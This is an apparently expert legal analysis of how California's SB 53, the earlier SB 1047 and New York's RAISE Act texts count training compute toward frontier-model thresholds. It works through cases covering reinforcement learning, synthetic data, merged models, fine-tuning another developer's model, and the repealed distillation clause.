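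Research on how best to divide compute does not yet settle where the ratio will end up. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fitted curves to small models, including a family with only 20 million parameters, and concluded that reinforcement learning should take a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) instead used a mathematical model of the stages and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls, with pre-training always receiving the most compute. Neither result comes from runs near 10^26 operations. If the second is right, *r* would stay below 1 when fine-tuning is small, and the clause would mainly affect original runs above 5 × 10^25.

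### Generated attempts and synthetic data

By the estimate given earlier, about 20% of the operations in reinforcement learning generate attempts, 20% evaluate them and 60% go into learning. In the worked example, learning therefore accounts for 1.8 × 10^25 of the 3 × 10^25 reinforcement learning operations. If the law counted only that part of reinforcement learning, the model's total would be 9.8 × 10^25, and it would not be a frontier model.

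The wording favors counting all the computing used in reinforcement learning, including generating and scoring attempts. The clause covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, which is broader than computing that adjusts parameters, and reinforcement learning requires attempts. Researchers count the same way. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) includes both generation and training in its compute figures, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the scoring of attempts as well. A developer would seem to have a weak case for excluding a separate model that acts as judge when its scores determine how the parameters change. The argument would be that the basic definition concerns operations the model "was trained using", and that the judge is not training anything.

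Attempts that the developer discards should count for the same reason, and there can be many of them. If the developer in the example generated ten attempts for every one it trained on, generation alone would take 6 × 10^25 operations instead of 6 × 10^24. Attempts are also getting longer. Cursor describes some that are hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests that the hardest tasks may need more than a million. Even at a million tokens per attempt, a 400-billion-parameter model would need about 7.5 million attempts to use the example's 3 × 10^25 operations.

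Some attempts both serve a customer and help train the model. Cursor puts Composer into its product, uses customers' reactions as scores, and releases an improved version several times a day. The operations that produce an answer for a paying customer are therefore also the first step of reinforcement learning. Cursor would have performed them anyway, which is a reason to leave them out, but the training could not take place without them, which is a reason to count them. The clause has no rule for dividing such operations between the two purposes, and a popular model could perform a very large number of them.

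Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model writes, raises a similar problem at an earlier stage. A 400-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^24 operations to write five trillion tokens. If those operations counted, a developer whose other training used 9.7 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold. An argument for counting them is that the developer performed them "for" the original training run. An argument against is that preparing data is a different activity from training on it, and that nobody would count the computing a publisher used to produce an electronic book.

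Practice also differs on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Denain and Wu treat it as research spending outside the final training run. The European Commission's guidelines include it in training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, though the Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not legally binding even in Europe. SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text leave the question open. If the data came from a larger model, whether that model's own training also counts is a question about distillation.

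A developer can also easily reclassify attempts as synthetic data. For example, it can have its model try each problem ten times, keep the one correct answer and fine-tune the model on it. This is close to reinforcement learning, but the developer could describe it as producing synthetic data and then fine-tuning. Per token kept, generation takes 20 operations per parameter and learning takes 6, so whether 77% of the computing counted would depend on the description. The better view is that all of it counts, because the computing and its purpose are the same under either description, but the texts do not make this explicit.

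### Merged models, successive releases and models that cross after release

Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their parameters. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, makes two copies, and trains one further in mathematics and the other in programming, using 2 × 10^25 operations for each. Each copy then has a total of 9 × 10^25 operations. Averaging them takes roughly a trillion more, which is negligible.

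The merged model could have any of three totals. Counting only one copy's history gives 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Adding the two copies' totals gives 1.8 × 10^26, but this counts the base twice. Counting every operation once gives 1.1 × 10^26. This last total is the most sensible, because all of that training shaped the merged parameters, and Denain and Wu likewise avoid counting a base model twice. But the clause refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular, so it does not clearly cover a model with two immediate predecessors.

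Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, a process called quantization. The compressed copy comes from the original training run, so its compute total includes that run, and a compressed frontier model remains a frontier model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the EU expressly reaches the same result.

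When a developer makes successive releases from one base model, the compute counted for each release depends on which model it starts from. In the table, a developer makes three releases from a base model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations.

| Release | Training added | Total if it continues from the previous release | Total if it starts again from the base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
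| 1.1 | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^25 |

The text is fairly clear on this point. It counts modifications to a "preceding" model, so the total should include the training of a model and its predecessors, whatever their version numbers, and exclude training that the developer gave only to sister models. Release 1.2 is a frontier model in the third column but not in the fourth.

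Restarting from the base model does not make the threshold easy to avoid, because the developer loses what the model learned in earlier releases, though it can recover some of that indirectly. Cursor names the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, or saved set of parameters, as the base of both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, and it uses earlier versions of Composer to help prepare the environments in which later ones train. An earlier version's work can therefore improve a later version that was not built from it. Whether that work counts toward the threshold is the same question that synthetic data raises.

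A model can also cross the threshold after its release. Suppose a developer releases a model in March that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train, and by September has added 6 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. The September version's total is 1.01 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model, because the clause counts "any subsequent" training, whether or not customers are already using the model. Copies of the March version that are still in use are not frontier models, because the later training did not add to the computing used to train them.

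The developer must publish a transparency report for the September version before or when it makes that version available to others. Both states require a report for a "new frontier model", and the September version is the developer's first frontier model. It should count as "new" even if it is only a small update to a familiar product. Otherwise a model could cross the threshold in a small step without any report, which would defeat much of the purpose of counting later training.

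Incident reporting can also differ between the two versions. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving the September version. SB 53 only encourages it to report those involving the March version, as the full text in AGORA shows, and the 2026 RAISE text does not include that encouragement.

### Material and substantial modifications

Both laws also require a transparency report for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This test is separate from the one for "material modifications", which determines what counts toward the cumulative total of 10^26 operations that a model must pass to be a frontier model. The substantial modification test applies only to models that have already passed that threshold, and determines whether a changed version needs its own report.

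The number of operations is a poor guide to whether a change is substantial. Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, a few millionths of the threshold. If it made the model stop refusing requests for help with weapons, the change would seem substantial. Conversely, a developer might use another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning and gain only a few points on a mathematics test.

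Neither law defines "substantially modified". Each requires a large frontier developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The developer largely writes its own test but must follow that test, and New York's penalties expressly cover large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers need not publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

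It is also unclear which earlier version an updated model should be compared with. A developer that updates its model several times a day could compare each version with the one before and find no substantial change, even though the model had changed a great deal since the last report. Comparing each version with the one described in that report would be more sensible, and a framework could include this rule, but neither law requires it.

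SB 1047 defined "post-training modification" broadly to include giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text have no equivalent definition. If a developer lets a frontier model operate a computer for the first time, the model may become much more useful and more dangerous without any change to its parameters. The developer could argue that it had modified only the product, not the model, and neither text rules this out.

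A third use of "material modification" concerns a developer's framework document. A large frontier developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, even if it has not changed any model.

New York can settle some of these questions more easily than California. According to Cooley, the 2026 RAISE text gives the new office in the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, including over additional reporting, while SB 53 gives California's administering agency no similar power. New York could therefore specify by rule when a modified model needs a new report, and the two states could end up applying the same words differently.

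## Models built on another developer's model

Many companies build AI products on a model that another developer trained. The easiest starting point is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and change. If one firm trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another then fine-tunes it, a law based on training compute needs a rule for which firm is responsible for the result. SB 1047 had an elaborate rule for this, while SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text have a single ambiguous clause.

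### SB 1047's line between new models and derivatives

Under the text of SB 1047 that AGORA archived, a firm created a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a compute cost above $10 million. The firm became the new model's developer, with the same duties as if it had trained the model from scratch. Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", which remained the original developer's responsibility. Derivatives also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed without fine-tuning, for example by connecting them to tools.

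The original developer had extensive duties for derivatives, even those made by strangers. Its safety protocol had to include a way to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before releasing a model, the developer had to take reasonable care to add safeguards against such harm and to make derivatives' actions traceable. It could not release the model if derivatives still posed such a risk. But it only had to be able to shut down copies that it controlled.

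*SB 1047 is Amended*, an essay by an early critic of the bill, objected that developers of open models would have to guard against other people's fine-tuning, even if doing so made the model perform worse. The amendments of 15 August 2024 gave these developers some protection. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, explained that a developer would not be liable if a malicious actor got no help from the developer's model and could have built a dangerous model just as easily from scratch.

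Wiener described the protection more broadly. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports him as saying that developers are not responsible if someone turns an open-source model into what is effectively a different one. But the bill decided whether a fine-tuned model counted as new by the computing operations and cost of the fine-tuning, not by how the model's behavior changed. The earlier example, a 100-million-token fine-tune that removed a model's refusals, would cost only a few hundred dollars on rented chips, so it would not create a new covered model.

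SB 1047's line between a derivative and a new model moved several times. An early draft counted a model as a derivative unless it was trained entirely independently, so even a very large fine-tune was a derivative. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the bill for having no reasonable way to tell a derivative from a new model. A later draft, which Mowshowitz reproduced, no longer counted a fine-tune as a derivative if it used more than 25% as much compute as the original training. The fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations then replaced the percentage.

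For a base model trained with 10^27 operations, a fine-tuner would have needed more than 2.5 × 10^26 operations to cross the 25% threshold, but needs only 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original compute, to reach the fixed threshold. When the base model is very large, the fixed threshold therefore makes the fine-tuner responsible at a much lower level of compute. The fine-tuner also doesn't need to know exactly how much compute the base model took to apply the fixed threshold.

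The $10 million condition came last, in the August amendments. According to Calvin, it was meant to protect open-source development, and no agency could change it. The same amendments made clear that each firm counted only its own fine-tuning, because an open model might already have undergone an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release. Calvin relied on common-law standards to stop firms from splitting a large job between them to evade the rule. The bill's definition of "person" would also have helped, because it included a group of persons "acting in concert". Two laboratories that agreed to perform 2 × 10^25 operations each would have counted as one developer with 4 × 10^25, but not two unconnected laboratories that happened to do the same work one after the other.

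### Fine-tunes costing $10 million or less

The August amendments also appear to have introduced a drafting error. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the July version as treating any copy of a covered model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its June analysis that fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more created a new covered model, regardless of cost. Every fine-tuned copy of a covered model was therefore either a derivative or a new covered model.

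The amendments then required a fine-tune to cost more than $10 million to meet either definition. This achieved the stated purpose for new covered models, but because the requirement also applied to derivatives, cheaper fine-tunes belonged to neither class on a literal reading.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither class | Derivative |
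| Above 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither class | New covered model |

The gap is large because most fine-tuning is cheap. On H100 chips at 40% utilization and $2 an hour, $10 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 operations, so any smaller fine-tune would be neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The lower left-hand cell would rarely have applied at 2024 prices, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million on the same assumptions. An H100 would have to rent for less than about $0.47 an hour to bring that below $10 million. Mowshowitz nevertheless expected the cost to fall below $10 million by January 2027.

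Analysts of the final bill did not adopt the literal reading. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. Mowshowitz, reviewing the bill clause by clause, concluded that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. The summary and Calvin both said that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning had no obligations, which is true on either reading. None of the three mentioned the mismatch between the definitions.

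A court would have had good reasons to agree with the analysts. The legislature would have had little apparent reason to make a developer responsible for a stranger's $11 million fine-tune but not for a $1,000 one that did more damage. Other provisions also supported their reading. The safety protocol had to address the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. Critical harm included harm that a covered model "materially enabled", so the original developer could have been liable for harm from a cheap fine-tune if its own model had made the harm possible.

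The bill's definition of derivatives weighs against treating a cheap fine-tune as a covered model. One could argue that the fine-tune was covered because its training history still included more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million, which would make the original developer responsible as the firm that performed the initial training. But the same reasoning would cover expensive fine-tunes below 3 × 10^25 operations, which the bill expressly called derivatives, so it would make that part of the definition pointless.

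### Whose operations count under SB 53

SB 53 has no separate category for derivative models and sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning. It adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The law defines "frontier developer" but not "the developer", and it does not specify who must have performed the original run.

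On one reading, a downstream developer must count all the compute already used to train the model it builds on. SB 53 refers to "a" preceding foundation model rather than the developer's own, and counts the original training run without specifying who performed it. A reader made this argument in a comment on *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was before the legislature, asking why someone who fine-tunes a model would not count the original run.

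The other reading is that "the developer" means the same firm throughout. The clause would then require a firm to count its own later training. A firm that fine-tuned another firm's model would count only the operations it performed itself.

The inheritance reading gives an odd result with three firms. Suppose one firm pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, a second adds 3 × 10^25 and a third adds 2 × 10^25. If the third firm inherits everything, its total is 1.1 × 10^26. But the clause mentions only the original run and the modifications that "the developer" applies. For the third firm, these add up to 8 × 10^25, which excludes the second firm's work. A supporter of inheritance could answer that the list is not complete and that the finished model "was trained using" all three amounts. That is reasonable, but it relies on the general definition of a frontier model, not on the wording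 of the clause.

*More on SB 53* took the opposite view from its commenter, based on the definition of a frontier developer. Under that definition, a person must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which the person "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. The post concluded that a company with more than $500 million in revenue could avoid the heavier duties by licensing someone else's model and customizing it. The legislature kept the quoted words in the final law.

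The definition's words about what the person has used are the best evidence against inheritance. In the ordinary sense of "used", a firm that downloads a model has not used the operations that produced it. If inheritance were the rule, those words would add nothing for a finished model, and the definition could have stopped at a person who "has trained" a frontier model.

The best reply is that the law may measure the person's use of compute by the same total as the model's. The person must have used as much compute "as would meet the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)", and subdivision (i) contains the cumulative clause. This reading is possible, but it requires treating another firm's past computing as something the person "has used".

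The legislative history slightly supports counting only a firm's own compute. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the regulated developers as those who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". That description fits a company that runs an enormous training job better than one that adapts the resulting model. But the committee's summary of the definitions left out the cumulative clause, so it may not have considered the question.

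Another reading counts compute differently for the model and the developer. A frontier model is defined by the compute it was trained with, which suggests counting the compute of everyone who trained it, while a frontier developer is defined by the compute that person has used, which suggests counting only their own. This reading fits the wording most closely, but it allows a frontier model to have no frontier developer.

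Most legal summaries do not discuss the problem. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) paraphrases the clause as covering modifications "applied to the model", which leaves out the disputed reference to the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the count is cumulative but not whose operations it includes. The National Law Review restates the test for a frontier developer without considering firms that build on another developer's model. The 2026 RAISE text uses the same words as SB 53, so the same dispute arises in New York.

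### Airbnb, Qwen and the risk of evasion

Curl (2025), in the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, described problems with either reading. Curl thought SB 53 seems to count the base model's compute, since it counts several stages of training. But that reading could cover companies far from the law's intended targets. Airbnb, for example, extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI.

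The example depends on whether the version of Qwen that Airbnb used took about 10^26 operations to train, which Alibaba has not disclosed. Airbnb could also argue that its fine-tuned version was no longer a foundation model, because Airbnb had designed it for one task. That argument would be stronger if the fine-tuned model could do little else, but a model usually keeps most of its general abilities after fine-tuning.

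The inheritance reading would also cover much smaller developers. Curl describes SB 53 as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but its lighter duties apply to frontier developers of any size. If a student spent a weekend fine-tuning an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and posted the result online, this reading would make the student a frontier developer. The student would have to publish a transparency report after adding less than a millionth of the model's compute. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant to cover such a person, although the student would not face a fine, because SB 53 allows penalties only against large frontier developers.

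Curl worries that if firms count only their own compute, application developers such as Cursor, the legal software company Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI could evade regulation by fine-tuning open models, and deploy systems at or near the frontier with limited oversight. How much oversight the public would lose depends on the base model. If the base model is a frontier model and its developer complies with the law, a transparency report on it already exists, and only a report on the changes is missing. If the base model is just below the threshold, there may be no report at all.

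Evasion would be even easier if one owner controlled both firms. One firm could pre-train a model and the other fine-tune it, with each using fewer than 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a frontier developer is large, but the definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates. SB 53's definitions also omit SB 1047's language about persons acting in concert. A court might well treat such an arrangement as a sham, but it would have to do so without support from the text.

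Curl proposed a compromise that would count all of a model's compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb, though Curl admits that the phrase would be ambiguous. The legislature would also have to change the law. Curl writes that California's Department of Technology can update the definition, but SB 53 only allows the department to recommend changes to the legislature. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but the legislature removed that power.

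Requiring a minimum amount of fine-tuning, as SB 1047 did, would exclude Airbnb and the student without any inquiry into their business. It would be less effective against a base model deliberately kept just below 10^26 operations, because a firm could then pass that threshold with less fine-tuning than the minimum.

### Two cases with two firms

Suppose a company releases an open general-purpose model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and an unrelated firm fine-tunes it using another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

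The original company is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because it neither trained nor intended to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. If its compute counts toward the downstream firm's total, the downstream firm has trained a frontier model and is a frontier developer. If each firm counts only its own operations, both to classify the model and to classify the developer, the downstream firm's total is 2 × 10^25 and there is no frontier model. If the law counts everyone's operations to classify the model but only the firm's own to classify the developer, the model is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer.

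Calling it a frontier model would then have almost no effect, because SB 53 places the duties to publish and report on frontier developers. The label would still matter slightly when members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, because some kinds of incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury, require only that the model be a frontier model. If one company had done all the training, it would have been a frontier developer on any reading.

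SB 1047 would probably not have covered this model either, because the base was not a covered model.

Suppose the base model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the downstream firm adds 4 × 10^25 at a cost of $50 million. At the same price per operation, the base model's compute cost $250 million, so it was a covered model under SB 1047. The fine-tuning exceeds both 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, so the result is a new covered model and the downstream firm is its developer. Before starting to fine-tune, the firm would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down.

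The original developer's protocol would have had to address the possibility that someone could use its model to create another covered model in a way that might cause critical harm. But according to Mowshowitz, responsibility for the new model itself would have passed to the fine-tuner.

Even SB 1047 left unclear whether the penalty in this case would depend on the cost of training the base model. The penalty for a first violation was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power "used to train the covered model". The maximum for the downstream firm was $5 million if that meant only the fine-tuning, or $30 million if it included the base model's training. The bill's separate treatment of fine-tuning supports the lower figure, but the wording of the penalty does not rule out the higher one.

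Under SB 53, the downstream firm is a frontier developer only if the base model's compute counts toward its total, which would then be 2.4 × 10^26 operations instead of 4 × 10^25. The original developer is a frontier developer either way. The table shows whether each text would regulate the downstream firm, assuming it has trained no other large models.

| Text and reading | Base of 9 × 10^25, with 2 × 10^25 added | Base of 2 × 10^26, with 4 × 10^25 added for $50 million |
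| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Probably not: the base was not a covered model | Yes: a new covered model |
| SB 53 and 2026 RAISE text, if the firm inherits earlier compute | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 and 2026 RAISE text, if the firm counts only its own compute | No | No |
| 2025 RAISE text | No: the firm spent less than $100 million | No: the firm spent less than $100 million |

The 2025 RAISE text had no fine-tuning rule, but these cases are clear under it because a developer counted as a "large developer" only if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models.

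If the downstream firm adds *r* times as many operations as the base model took, the dispute over inheritance matters only when the base model took between 10^26 ÷ (1 + *r*) and 10^26 ÷ *r* operations. If the base model took fewer, the firm is below the threshold even if it inherits all of them, and if the base model took more, the firm's own training is enough to exceed the threshold.

| Downstream training compared with the base | Base models for which the readings disagree |
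| --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.9 × 10^25 to 10^28 |
| 20% (the second case) | 8.3 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 |
| 100% | 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 5.7 times (Cursor's Composer 2.5) | 1.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^25 |

When a developer lightly fine-tunes a frontier model, the outcome almost always depends on which reading is chosen. The choice hardly matters for a company that trains as heavily as Cursor did. If more application developers train that heavily, fewer will be able to rely on the argument that the base model's compute belongs to someone else.

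### When a third party changes a frontier model

*More on SB 53* also raised the question of whether an original developer has new duties when an unaffiliated third party modifies its model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" but does not specify who must have modified it. The original developer may not know about the change, and with an open-weight model the person responsible may be anonymous. The post suggested adding a sentence to exclude such changes, but the final law does not contain one.

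The risk to original developers is probably smaller than the post suggested. The duty to publish applies when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, which means making it available to a third party. A company that released its own model is not deploying a version that someone else later makes from it, though it could be if it offered that version to customers on its own cloud service.

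SB 53 is less clear about incident reports. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but the law does not explain whether these include modified copies of an open model it released. A large frontier developer's framework must also address catastrophic risks that the developer's deployment of a model would foreseeably and materially contribute to. For an open-weight model, that could include the risk that someone will remove its safeguards.

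These duties are still much lighter than SB 1047's. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 1047, which required developers to take steps against downstream misuse, with SB 53, which does not make them liable for it.

### Undisclosed compute and the lack of official guidance

A firm that must count the base model's training compute as part of its own needs to know that figure, and Curl points out that developers do not always disclose it. An open-weight model's files show how many parameters it has but not how many tokens it processed in training, so downstream firms and regulators may be unable to tell whether the base model's compute exceeds the threshold.

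SB 53 does little to help a downstream firm find out how many operations were used to train its base model, because a transparency report does not have to state the number. If a developer publishes a report because its model is a frontier model, the firm can infer that training took more than 10^26 operations. The firm can infer much less from the absence of a report, since training may have taken 2 × 10^25 operations or 9.9 × 10^25, or the developer may not have complied.

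The difficulty is greatest when the base model is just below the threshold, because a modest amount of fine-tuning could take the total over it. SB 53 has no provision allowing a downstream firm to rely on a reasonable estimate. Counting only the computing operations a firm performs itself would avoid the problem, since each firm has records of its own training.

California has not yet settled the question. The California Department of Technology is reviewing the definitions, but its official page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the statutory wording without interpreting it. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer and colleagues, still listed which companies the law should apply to among the choices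 California had to make in implementing it.

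## New York's distillation trigger and its repeal

A firm can also benefit from another developer's model through knowledge distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher) without copying its parameters. Only the 2025 RAISE text had a rule for this, which classed some students as frontier models even though their own training took far fewer than 10^26 operations. New York's legislature removed the rule in 2026, and neither state now has one.

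### How a student gets by on fewer operations

A page from the internet gives a model in training one correct next word at a time, whereas a teacher model can supply the probability of every possible next word, or a complete worked solution to a hard problem. The student model also skips the failed attempts the teacher learned from, so its developer does not pay for them.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1, its much bigger reasoning model. It gave another copy a long course of reinforcement learning without a teacher model. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, the first copy scored 72.6% and the second scored 47%, while R1 scored 79.8%.

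If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, each pass through them took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a sixty-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. A pass would cost around $2,000 on H100 chips at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. But the student still depended on Alibaba's earlier pre-training of the base model on some 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The student was also further behind R1 on graduate-level science questions, scoring 62% against R1's 71.5%.

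Curl argues that distillation strains compute-based regulation because it widens the gap between a model's compute and its capabilities. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly named distillation as one reason some models below a compute threshold may merit inclusion, in its comments on the draft report of California's expert working group.

### The conditions in the 2025 RAISE text

The 2025 definition of a frontier model had two paragraphs. Paragraph (a) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Paragraph (b) added any model that a developer produced by applying knowledge distillation to a paragraph (a) model, if the new model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The New York State Senate's text defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with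 "similar or equivalent capabilities".

In supervised learning, each example comes with a target answer, and training moves the model towards it. Copying the teacher's probabilities and fine-tuning on its written answers both fit this description. Reinforcement learning fits poorly, because the student receives a score instead of an answer to copy. Some developers combine the two by having the student write its own attempt and the teacher supply the probabilities it would have given to each word. The word "any" favors including this method, since the student still learns from targets that the teacher set.

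It is less clear whether the clause covered pre-training on text that a teacher model generated. Engineers usually call next-word prediction "self-supervised" because the text provides its own targets, so a developer could have argued that the clause did not apply. The better answer is that it did, because the targets were the teacher's output, whatever engineers call the method.

The text did not explain how to measure "smaller". For example, a mixture-of-experts teacher might have 400 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for any one token, while its student has 70 billion, all active. The student would take less space to store but over five times as many operations per token to run. Total parameters are the more natural measure of size, but many developers keep that number secret, so an outside firm might not have known whether its student was smaller than the teacher. The clause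 did not cover a student of exactly the same size, however well it imitated the teacher.

"Similar or equivalent capabilities" was even vaguer. A student that matched its teacher only at translation would probably not have qualified, because the phrase refers to capabilities in general. It is less clear whether a student like DeepSeek's, which is several points behind its teacher on one test and nearly ten behind on another, would have qualified. SB 1047's early equivalence clause raised a similar problem, but it required developers to predict performance before training. New York's duties began at deployment, so a developer could at least test the finished student against its teacher.

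The teacher had to meet every condition in paragraph (a). If cheap chips had cut the cost of training a 1.2 × 10^26-operation teacher to $93 million, neither it nor any of its students would have been a frontier model.

### What the $5 million floor excluded

On H100s at 40% utilization and $2 an hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. A student model with 50 billion active parameters would use that many if it trained on nearly 12 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a few billion tokens of a teacher model's answers takes far less compute, so the clause applied mainly to student models trained at very large scale.

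The result could again depend on the meaning of "final training run", the phrase that limited which compute counted towards cost. DeepSeek's student would have cost a few thousand dollars if only the distillation counted, and about $4.9 million, still just below the floor, if Alibaba's pre-training was included. R1 was also far too small to qualify as a teacher under paragraph (a). The compute the teacher used to write the examples probably did not count, because it was not part of the student's training run, but the text was unclear on this.

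The minimum cost was a late addition to the distillation clause, which had none in the New York State Senate's first print of the bill. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* explained why this mattered, using a hypothetical hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models and whose intern spent a few hundred dollars distilling a frontier model. Without a minimum, the intern's model would also have been a frontier model. The bill's duties would still not have applied to the fund unless its specialized models were frontier models, because only spending on frontier models counted towards the $100 million developer test.

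An earlier version, which another commenter quoted, put the $5 million figure in the definition of a "large developer". Cooley describes the original act's developer test as it stood in that version, although the signed text had moved the figure to the distillation clause.

### Five students of one teacher

Suppose a laboratory has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $281 million. The table shows how the 2025 RAISE text would have applied to five students of this model, each smaller than the teacher and nearly as capable.

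| Student | Frontier model? | Duties for its developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory distills its own model for $6 million | Yes | Yes |
| An outside firm does the same through purchased access | Yes | No, unless it had spent over $100 million on training frontier models |
| The laboratory spends $6 million on a second student, using only the first student's outputs | Probably not | Probably not |
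| The laboratory spends $6 million on a student that learns only by reinforcement learning, with the teacher scoring its attempts | Probably not | Probably not |
| The laboratory distills its own model for $4 million | No | No |

The teacher alone made the laboratory a large developer. The laboratory would have had to publish a safety protocol before deploying the $6 million student, and could not have deployed it if doing so would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The student took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 2% of the teacher's total.

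The outside firm would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. Its model would have qualified even if the firm had no access to the teacher's parameters, because the definition covered training on "the output" of a larger model. But the firm's $6 million was far below the $100 million that the developer test required. Because each student counted as a frontier model, a firm could in principle have reached that total by distillation alone, with 17 students at $6 million each. A firm could also have become a large developer by buying a student from the laboratory, whatever it had spent, if the laboratory transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model.

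Spending $5 million on distillation affected only whether the model qualified as a frontier model. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's client alert, lists this spending among the criteria for being a large developer, so a reader could easily think it was enough on its own to qualify a developer.

The clause did have some indirect effect on distillation by outsiders. The laboratory's safety protocol had to describe tests of whether others could use its model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A distilled model costing more than $5 million counted as a frontier model, so those tests had to consider distillation by outsiders. If an outsider distilled the model without permission, the laboratory might also have had to report an "unauthorized use", but only if the incident gave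 demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

The second student was not covered because the clause required a teacher that qualified under paragraph (a), and its teacher was a frontier model only under paragraph (b). This kept the definition from extending to every later student in a chain, but it also left a loophole. A laboratory could have trained an intermediate student, kept it private and released only the next one, though it would have had to pay for two rounds of training, and the model would probably have lost some ability in each. A second student that also learned from the original teacher's outputs would have been covered.

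The reinforcement learning case is limited to a student trained only with reinforcement learning. A developer that first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers would still have produced it by applying knowledge distillation, at least in part. The $5 million test referred to the compute cost of the model, not of the distillation, so it is unclear whether the developer could have left out the cost of the reinforcement learning.

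The $6 million and $4 million student models may differ only in how efficiently their training runs used the chips, since a run that costs $6 million at 40% utilization costs $4 million at 60%.

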